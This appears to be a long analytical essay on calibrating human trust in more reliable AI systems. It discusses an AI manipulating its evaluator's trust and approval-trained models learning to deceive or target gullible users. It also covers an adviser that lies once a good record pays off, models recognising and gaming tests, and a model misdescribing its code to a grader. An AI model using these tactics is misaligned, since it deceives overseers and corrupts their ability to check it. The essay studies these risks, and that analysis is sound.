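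How much this helps depends on whether the evaluator can check answers. If checks are possible, an evaluator at 60% trust would check all 100 answers, for a loss of 100. At 90%, they would check only the 34 disagreements and miss 3 errors, for a loss of 94, so the trick reduces their loss by 6. If checks are impossible, the evaluator at 60% trust relies on their own verdicts and gets 30 wrong, while at 90% they follow the AI and get 10 wrong. With a loss of 20 per error, the trick reduces their loss by 400.

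#### The case for allowing it

Goldman himself defended some influence of this general kind in 1991, which he called epistemic paternalism. One of his examples was the law of evidence, under which courts keep some true information from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. Courts do this without asking jurors whether they want to hear it. If this is acceptable because it leads to more accurate verdicts, a trick that corrects an evaluator's prejudice might be acceptable too.

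In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people tend to be overconfident, so they can't be relied on to adopt aids that would improve their judgment. Others may therefore sometimes have to impose these aids without consulting them. The stubborn evaluator is a good example. Ahlstrom-Vij considers such interference justified only if the evidence makes it very likely that everyone affected will end up better off in what they believe, and if other reasons, such as moral ones, don't count against it.

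Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where requiring people to opt out instead of opting in greatly increases registrations because changing the default takes effort. One could call this beneficial manipulation, but they note that it may still be harmful in a way, because it overrides people's autonomy or deliberation.

A defender of the trick could add that people acquire a lot of reasonable trust by accident. A student may start listening to a good teacher because she is funny, then keep listening because she turns out to be right. On this view, how trust begins matters less than whether experience can correct it later.

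#### Trust that outlasts reliability

One objection to the trick is that it would work equally well if the AI became worse. Suppose an update reduces the AI's reliability from 90% to 65%, but the evaluator's trust stays at 90%. In a set of 100 questions, they check the 44 on which they disagree with the AI and accept the other 56 unchecked, of which 10.5 are wrong on average. Their loss is 44 for the checks plus 210 for the wrong answers, or 254, compared with 100 for checking everything. The extra loss of 154 is as much as the trick would save on about 26 such sets while the AI was still 90% reliable.

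The evaluator might notice the change, because the checks show them who was right. The AI was right in 79% of disagreements before the update, but is right in only 44% after it. If the AI used the trick only once and then let the evaluator adjust their trust in response to such results, that trust could become warranted, as the student's trust in the teacher did. But if the AI keeps using the trick to hold trust at 90%, the results have no effect on it.

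In the cases where the trick seemed most helpful, the evaluator can't check the AI's answers. They will have no way to tell that the AI has got worse, and will make 35 mistakes instead of the 30 they would have made alone.

#### Bypassing the evaluator's reasons

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. It holds that deception and a lack of transparency always cause a high degree of process harm because they circumvent a person's ability to decide rationally. By this standard, tricking an evaluator into deferring to a more reliable AI does harm even if every verdict improves.

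The paternalist can rightly answer that the evaluator's prejudice wasn't rational either, so the trick only replaced one unreasoned attitude with another. But the evaluator is still as easy to influence as before. The same imitation could have raised their trust to 99%, or raised their trust in a much worse AI. If they would listen, showing them why the prejudice was mistaken would make them better able to judge the next system.

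The court example also helps the AI less than it seems to. The judge who excludes evidence is not on trial, follows public rules, and can be overruled on appeal. An AI that adjusts its own evaluator's trust is more like a defendant who finds a secret way to make the jury like him. Even if he is innocent and the jury reaches the correct verdict because of what he did, his acquittal would be weak evidence of his innocence.

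#### Consent

Carroll and colleagues point out that people can't consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist influence they don't want. The evaluator never agreed to have their trust adjusted, and neither did the users and developers who rely on the evaluator's approval.

But an evaluator could agree in advance to something similar. Suppose they know they underrate AI systems and ask an independent tester to design a display that brings their trust to the right level. The tester measures the AI's reliability every week and adjusts the colours and wording to match. The display still works partly through psychological effects that the evaluator doesn't notice at the time. But the evaluator has consented to this, and if the AI got worse, the tester would change the display and the evaluator's trust would fall.

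This arrangement seems acceptable, so using an unconscious effect can't by itself make the original trick illegitimate. The more serious problems are that the AI controls the trust placed in it and that its influence over the evaluator doesn't depend on its staying reliable. Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions support the same conclusion. They require strong evidence that the interference will help, and anyone with that evidence about the AI could give it to the developers, who could then replace the stubborn evaluator or openly set up a display of this kind.

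### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It includes a passage on preserving people's epistemic autonomy, roughly their ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves. Askell and colleagues accept that people will depend on AI for information they can't easily verify, as they already depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. They consider this appropriate only if the source is reliable and people's trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". They want Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust in AI depends on whether that trust is warranted.

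This is very close to the causal test, and it rules out the trick even when the AI is reliable. The passage also gives a warning sign of manipulation, which is that Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. An evaluator would probably be upset to learn that the AI had imitated their phrasing to gain their trust. The warning sign is less useful for flattery, because some people know they are being flattered and enjoy it. It also wouldn't flag an uncheckable claim about reliability that the AI makes openly.

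Other parts of the document cover some of these gaps. Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, and this would rule out misleading an evaluator by showing only easy cases. Legitimate ways of changing beliefs include sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude should use only legitimate means to influence those who oversee it, including Anthropic.

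*Claude's Constitution* concedes that training may not produce the behaviour it describes. Its opening on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 closely matches the January text, and still makes the document the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's objection that the constitution avoids some hard questions, including what happens if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to a trustworthy environment for information. Such a conflict could arise over whether to tell people frankly which questions Claude does badly on. Doing so would make their trust more accurate, but Anthropic might lose customers.

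In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose that a trustworthy AI source should be demonstrably competent, make falsifiable claims, and show epistemic virtues such as truthfulness, humility about what it knows and willingness to revise its beliefs.

For competence, they want agreed thresholds in each domain before wide deployment, and they want experts to supervise the tests. They also want tests of whether an AI stays accurate as the world changes. An AI that learns there is a new pope, for instance, should also update what it says about the Church's positions on particular issues. These tests would help because an AI's old track record may no longer apply.

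To meet the falsifiability test, the AI should be able to state how it reached a conclusion, what tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold. Marchal and colleagues insist that this account should match the AI's actual reasoning, and they acknowledge that current models' written reasoning often doesn't. They also warn that people can place too much confidence in a conclusion merely because it comes with an explanation. An AI could therefore meet all these requirements and still win trust because its explanations are long.

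An AI can have all three properties without people trusting it because of them. An honest and competent AI could still be popular mostly for its pleasant manner. The properties do make warranted trust possible, since published competence tests and falsifiable claims give people evidence to respond to. Anthropic's requirement adds that people should actually respond to it. The requirement doesn't specify how much sensitivity is "suitable", but Jacovi and colleagues' experiment could be used to quantify it.

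Marchal and colleagues expect scoring answers to become less useful once AI systems outperform people in important areas. They suggest evaluating the plausibility, testability and internal consistency of the reasoning instead. Plausibility is the riskiest to rely on, because a fluent explanation can seem plausible to someone who can't follow it. Consistency is also limited, since a consistent argument can start from a false premise. Testability is more helpful, because an AI that states what would show its answer to be wrong gives the evaluator something to look for and perhaps, as with Goldman's eclipse, an observation they can later make themselves.

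## Trust built by a system that is rewarded for approval

To trust an AI with good reason, an evaluator needs evidence that would have looked different if the AI were less reliable. Training the AI on approval makes that evidence harder to get, because the AI can earn more approval by changing what the evaluator accepts than by correcting its mistakes.

### What approval rewards

In the running example, the AI earns 66 approvals out of 100 when the evaluator judges alone and 100 when the evaluator defers. If its developers removed all its errors but the evaluator still judged alone, it would earn only 70, because even a perfect AI loses approval whenever the evaluator is wrong.

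A little deference earns the AI about as many approvals as perfect accuracy would. If the evaluator adopts the AI's verdict on 12 questions out of 100 and judges the other 88 alone, the AI earns 12 + 0.66 × 88, or about 70 approvals.

| What the AI does | Approvals out of 100 | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as it does now | 66 | 90 |
| Stops making mistakes | 70 | 100 |
| Predicts the evaluator's verdict and repeats it | 100 | 70 |
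| Wins full deference | 100 | 90 |
| Wins full deference, then answers at random | 100 | 50 |

An AI that repeats what the evaluator already thinks, which is known as sycophancy, gives 20 fewer correct answers. If the AI instead persuades the evaluator to defer, its answers stay as good as they were, which looks much better. But once the evaluator defers on everything, approval no longer depends on the AI's answers, so further training on approval does nothing to keep them correct.

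Even with independent checks, an AI can still gain more approval by winning deference than by removing its errors. Suppose someone establishes the right answer on a random 20% of questions, and the AI gets approval on those only when it is correct. The AI would then gain about 5 approvals per 100 questions by removing all its errors, but 27 by winning deference on the unchecked questions. The two gains would be equal only if checks covered 75% of the questions.

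These figures show what training would reward, not necessarily what the AI would learn. Trial and error can reinforce a way of winning trust only if the AI tries it and it works before the evaluator gives the rating. A sentence like "I have verified this" could win trust immediately, while a campaign to improve the AI's reputation over several months might never affect the ratings that developers train on.

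### What models learned from simulated users

The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, which produced the chatbot that lied about bookings, show how readily training leads to such methods. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, and used other language models to simulate the users who rated it. The conversations covered bookings, therapy-style talk, advice on whether to try something harmful, and politics, with 28 variants of these settings and about 128,000 opening prompts.

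The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of training on ratings, it was encouraging violence, theft and drug use in the therapy conversations, because the simulated users rated it higher when it supported what they wanted to do. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user would reward harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to as little as 2%. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the first group while giving the second appropriate advice. It could do this even when the profiles didn't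 describe anyone as gullible.

In this experiment, the model treated people worst when they were most inclined to defer to it. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, in which case they might reasonably conclude that the model was safe.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Training on ratings often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores didn't differ from the original model's. Williams and colleagues then added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, so an evaluator who relied on the scores would have trusted the model more even though it was almost as harmful in those conversations as before.

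The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. It stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect than lying.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about deference on factual questions, because they involved no real people and most of the simulated users rewarded agreement or good news. A study by Wen and others in the same year gives more direct evidence. According to Williams and colleagues, the study included tests with real people and found that training on human feedback could teach models to "convince humans that they are correct even when they are wrong".

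Paid raters may be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it. But it can still learn what wins the average rater's approval, which might include confident assurances that its answers are accurate.

### Using a source to certify itself

The philosophers Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen drew attention in the early 2000s to a bad way of checking a source, now known as bootstrapping. In Vogel's example, a driver believes her fuel gauge without ever having tested it. She sees it read "full", concludes that the tank is full, and then concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Each step seems fine, but she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

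An evaluator who accepts 100 of the AI's answers and then counts them as 100 successes makes the same mistake. Under the rule used earlier for estimating success rates, they would put the AI's reliability at 101/102, or 99%, even if the AI had guessed every answer.

Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that it is reliable. The anti-reductionist view of testimony is one such theory. Requiring evidence of reliability first would avoid the problem, but that evidence would have to come from another source, which would also have to be shown to be reliable. A less drastic answer is to let people trust a source by default without counting that trust as a test of the source. This is enough for the evaluator, because a test that the AI could not have failed gives no information about how reliable it is.

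Bootstrapping is easy to spot in the fuel-gauge case, but an evaluator who has learned a subject partly from the AI can do it without noticing. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the evaluator has unknowingly absorbed its views on 20 questions out of 100. The two agree on those 20 and on 62% of the other 80, or about 70 questions in total. If the evaluator assumes all the verdicts were independent and applies the earlier correction, they will estimate that the AI is right 99% of the time.

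*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on a benchmark that gives models opportunities to take improper shortcuts, but the grader marked a few runs as cheating. When peralice, an experienced tester, skimmed those runs, the model's description of its solutions at first persuaded them that the grader was mistaken. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own code, giving slightly different numbers from the ones it had used, and that the difference mattered.

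### An adviser that waits

A record can mislead even if someone else has verified every answer, because a source may be reliable only until it has something to gain from a lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who is unsure of someone's motives and must decide whether to trust them based only on their actions. The other party then benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations also benefits from exploiting that reputation.

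In a small example of the same kind, an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that an adviser is friendly and a 10% chance that it is hostile. The evaluator faces ten questions, nine with a stake of 1 and a last one with a stake of 20. The evaluator gains the stake by following a true answer, loses it by following a false one, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring the adviser. The hostile adviser's gains and losses are the reverse of the evaluator's. The evaluator learns the truth after each question and stops listening after one lie.

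1. If the hostile adviser lies on the first question, it gains 1 and then nothing more.
2. If it tells the truth nine times, it loses 9. It can then lie on the last question and gain 20, which leaves it 11 ahead. So it waits.
3. A friendly adviser also tells the truth nine times. Both kinds of adviser produce the same record, so after nine correct answers the evaluator should still think there is a 10% chance that the adviser is hostile.
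4. The evaluator should follow the adviser on the last question anyway, because they can expect to gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16. If the adviser is hostile, they lose 20.

If the last stake were only 5, the hostile adviser would give up 9 by waiting and later gain only 5, so it would lie immediately. A true first answer would then show that the adviser was friendly. How much a clean record proves therefore depends on how much a dishonest source could later gain by having one.

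An evaluator might respond by raising the stakes gradually. A hostile adviser loses the stake each time it tells the truth and gains it when it lies. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, its losses from telling the truth always add up to 1 less than the next stake. Its net gain is therefore 1 no matter when it first lies, so it has no reason to wait. If the stakes rise more slowly, waiting makes it worse off.

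This defence works only if the hostile adviser loses something by answering honestly. An AI that earns approval for correct answers loses nothing by building a good record, and may even gain from it. With the same five stakes, it would do best to answer the first four questions correctly and lie on the fifth, for a gain of 16 instead of 1. Real AI systems also make honest mistakes, so one lie doesn't give them away. An AI that can answer 95 of 100 questions correctly could deliberately lie on five of those and still have a 90% record.

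The AI's record could mislead in this way even if the AI has no hostile aims. It could learn to give correct answers to the kinds of questions people check and convincing answers to the rest.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, propose limiting what an AI of unknown aims can do instead of trying to infer those aims. In their model, each patient a treatment helps adds 1 to the total and each patient it harms subtracts 1. The designer knows what share of each group the treatment would help and fixes how many patients in the group to treat, and the AI chooses which ones. Suppose the treatment would help 90% of a group. Treating everyone yields 0.8 per patient. If the AI must treat exactly 90% and can tell who would benefit, an aligned AI raises this to 0.9 and a misaligned one lowers it to 0.7. If the treatment would help only half of a group, an AI that chooses which half to treat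 could gain or lose 0.5 per patient.

Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer restrict the AI's information, which limits how well a misaligned AI can pick out the patients it would harm. They find that a designer who worries a lot about the worst case should use the AI only for groups where helping and harming are about equally likely, because that is where the designer's own information is least useful. The method doesn't require a record of good behaviour, but the designer has to get the overall success rates from a source other than the AI.

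### Models that recognise tests

The hostile adviser in the example knew when the stakes were high. An AI could exploit trust similarly if it could detect when someone was testing it, and models increasingly consider that possibility. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by the institute's researchers (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that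 within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

An AI can consider whether a question is a test without recognising that it is one. But suppose an AI recognises 96% of test questions, and is right 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 60% of the time otherwise. Its average test score would be 88.8%, even though it would be less reliable than the evaluator in real use. An evaluator would need about 2,500 test questions to distinguish it, with reasonable confidence, from an AI that is right 90% of the time everywhere. If it recognised only half of the test questions, its score would fall to 75%, and 100 questions would normally be enough to tell them apart.

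How often the AI suspects a test in ordinary use matters just as much. An AI that also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, and behaved well whenever it did, would be about as reliable in use as in testing. The institute's 96% figure covers only test runs, so the rate in ordinary use remains unknown.

Suspecting that it is being tested also has to change what the model does. When peralice added a line to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice spent only a few days on this, tested a single task, and calls the result very tentative.

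cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Investigators there looked inside the model with interpretability tools during automated audits, and a judge model scored what they found. In 43% of the transcripts, the score meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't correct the test results for it.

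In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for models that most often misstated what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one both changed its performance substantially, but in opposite directions.

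This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. It also means that an evaluator can't correct for the error by subtracting the same number of points from every test score, because the error can go either way and its size depends on what the model infers about the test.

Auditing real use avoids much of the difficulty. A developer could pick 100 of last month's answers at random and have someone independently check which were right. The AI would have had no test to recognise, because the answers were picked after it gave them. But such an audit works only for questions that someone can settle, and it will usually miss rare opportunities to gain by lying. If one question in a thousand offers such an opportunity, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none.

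### Whether people could learn enough to defer on AI safety

AI safety research is an especially hard case. Few people can reliably judge its arguments, and an error in a plan for controlling a much more capable system might go unnoticed until it is too late to correct. Yet some safety researchers want AI systems to take over most of this work.

One proposal calls deferring to a more reliable AI "passing the buck". Developers would have to show only that deferring is safer than keeping human researchers in charge, not that it is safe in absolute terms. The AI must be at least as capable as the people it replaces. It must also be trustworthy, meaning that its behaviour under evaluation is representative of its later behaviour in every way that matters for safety. Trustworthiness is harder to verify than capability, and harder still when the AI can recognise that it is being tested.

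Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones can't train a trustworthy adviser on the subject. He imagined a funding organisation that holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong about AI. Its judges always give the prize to an essay that says the danger is even smaller than the organisation thinks. Training on those judgments would produce an AI that reassures the organisation.

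When evaluators are wrong more often than right, rewarding an AI for approval favors wrong answers. If an evaluator approves the answers it agrees with and is right on only 40% of yes/no questions, an AI that is always right gets 40 approvals out of 100, and one that is always wrong gets 60. At 50%, accuracy makes no difference to approval. At 70%, accuracy increases approval, but an AI that can predict the evaluator's mistakes gets even more by repeating them. More ratings from the same evaluators would not help in any of these cases.

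The proposal's defender agreed that developers shouldn't train an AI to repeat their current opinions. Most of its ability would come from tasks with checkable answers, followed by some training on harder ones. People would then examine how it revises its conclusions in response to new evidence. If it does so as sensibly as the most sensible people, and isn't faking, its conclusions after long work should be about as good as those people would have reached in the same time. An evaluator may well recognise a reasonable response to evidence without knowing the answer, much as a teacher can see that a student is working carefully on a problem the teacher hasn't solved.

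Critics doubted that good performance on checkable tasks would carry over to uncheckable ones, and the same doubt applies to predicting behavior in deployment from a test record. They also asked what developers would do if they caught the AI planning to deceive them. Training against the signs of deception might remove the deception or only hide it, and the developers would not know which. The defender suggested using one detection method to judge whether training against another had worked. A critic agreed that this could bring some progress, but only if developers constantly suspected that they were fooling themselves.

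The proposal includes one form of evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's word. People would read samples from the logs of its research, and developers would insert known acts of sabotage to measure how many their monitoring misses. But a more capable AI might think of sabotage that the developers would not, and catching the inserted kind is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the AI's own.

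In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt and Stastny expect that refusing to defer will become increasingly impractical as AI systems improve. If there is no time for anything better, they would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). These systems would need good judgment even in areas where nobody finds out who was right. They would not have to be perfect, since a good enough AI might improve the alignment and judgment of its successors.

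Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently when they recognise a test, although they say that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. Given a good start, they tentatively put the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at more than 90%, with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. An evaluator who doesn't yet know whether the AI is scheming can't rely on that estimate for reassurance. If the evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance of a good start, the estimate supports only about 63% confidence in a good outcome by that route.

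## How evaluators respond to advice from a more reliable AI

Evaluators who get advice from a more reliable AI can mistakenly accept wrong answers that they could have caught, or reject right ones. Researchers have measured both mistakes, but mostly in doctors and in volunteers answering ordinary questions. Few experiments involve people whose task is to judge AI outputs, so conclusions about evaluators rely heavily on studies of other kinds of work.

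### Whether people with AI advice beat the AI

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the most recent overview, is an automated meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI that updates itself as new studies appear. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

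This repeats an older result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that wasn't generative. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare unlike tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, and when people were better alone, it did better than they did by 0.46.

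Better AI hasn't removed the shortfall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave reason to think the shortfall was going away. But *AutoAnalysis* found it again in newer studies that barely overlap with the ones they analyzed.

The design of the experiments may be partly to blame. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most of the studies neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Many evaluators don't get such feedback either.

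In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Someone who copied the AI every time would have matched its score, so a person could score lower only by overriding more right answers than wrong ones, not by deferring too much. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Out of every 100 reviews, people with the AI's help therefore overrode four more of its right answers than its wrong ones.

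The same experimenters also tested people on pictures of birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

#### Dividing the questions

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports that combining human and AI judgments beat the AI alone when people judged only some of the questions. People recruited online did an evaluator's job, checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%, a difference in reliability similar to the one in the running example.

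The AI fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority verdict of several raters was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' majority verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

That gain almost disappeared on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 laypeople questions from a set of 1,886 that covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the majority verdict of the laypeople got 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between the AI and the laypeople got 69.3%. The study was far too small to show that this 0.4-point gain was real.

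People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so assigning each question to whichever would answer it correctly would have scored about 78%. But those questions were hard to identify in advance. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Experts might have done much better than these laypeople, and GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models.

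### Following wrong advice

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different parts of the fact-checker's work to different groups of raters, with about 72 people in each group, and comparing them with a group that had no help. The table gives the results for the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

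| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| The AI's verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
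| All of these, with confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were the most accurate when the AI was right and the least accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The interface had warned these raters in several places that the AI could mislead them.

Doctors respond to wrong advice in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations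 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it was right on about 62% of the altered ones. The errors therefore misled some physicians, but many resisted them or never looked at ChatGPT's advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

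The trial had no group working without AI, so the scores can't show whether the extra mistakes came from believing bad advice, from merely lacking good advice, or from both.

An earlier experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The pattern of suggestions resembled that of the adviser that tells the truth until it has won enough trust to benefit from lying.

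The researchers in both medical experiments planted many more errors than a reliable AI would make, in half the cases for some physicians and in 30% of the later mammograms. A source that is wrong that often may be no more accurate than the doctor. So the results show how people react to a wrong answer, but are a poor guide to whether deference reduces accuracy overall.

Physicians show less sign of copying in ordinary clinical work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, a statistical classifier did barely better than chance at identifying from physicians' notes which of them had used the chatbot. The notes also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the comparison didn't test what physicians would do if the chatbot's assessment were wrong.

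Over-reliance can be a sensible way to save effort. Jain and colleagues cite research that describes it as a trade-off between the effort of thinking a question through and the benefit of a better answer, and Xu and colleagues noticed that people used the AI's suggestions as a shortcut mainly on tedious tasks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that agreeing with an AI can also feel safer, because a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. An evaluator whose employer reviews rejections but not approvals would feel the same pressure.

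### Ignoring right advice

Rejecting the AI's correct answers gets less attention than accepting its wrong ones, although it is the mistake that makes people less accurate than the AI. In the fact-checking study, no form of help came close to eliminating this mistake. Even when raters saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and quotations, they were wrong on about 14% of the sentences it had judged correctly. They may have had reason to be wary, because these were the AI's least confident answers.

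*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The physicians with access to the model may have gained little because they distrusted it or because they asked it the wrong questions. The scores don't show which.

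*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the study of both mistakes back to the 1980s, long before language models. Researchers at that time found that people followed computer advice even when it was clearly wrong. They also listed operators' distrust of their control systems among the causes of several accidents, including a train accident in Baltimore.

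Telling people how reliable a system is has had mixed results. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system gave users a more accurate idea of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of a military aid for identifying targets, however, people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than those who didn't. An evaluator could thus know how reliable the AI is and still not take its advice. So a test that asks people how much they trust a system may not predict what they do when they disagree with it.

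### Raising trust without raising accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared how confident people were in a language model's answers with how often the answers were right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

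According to UC Irvine's (2025) summary, the researchers distinguish two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model itself can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The two gaps need different remedies. An evaluator who is too confident in every answer could correct the calibration gap by trusting all the answers less, but would be no better at choosing which ones to check.

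Length therefore raises trust whether or not the AI has earned it, much as the earlier comparison of trust-building methods suggested. Similarly, in the fact-checking study, showing reasoning with a verdict made raters more likely to accept the verdict both when it was right and when it was wrong. Across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding an explanation made no significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI performed together.

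The order of an AI's answers can also sway people. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants fixed on the first and discounted the second, even when the second was right. A system that learned which answer to put first could win approval without making any answer more convincing.

### Whether reliance erodes skill

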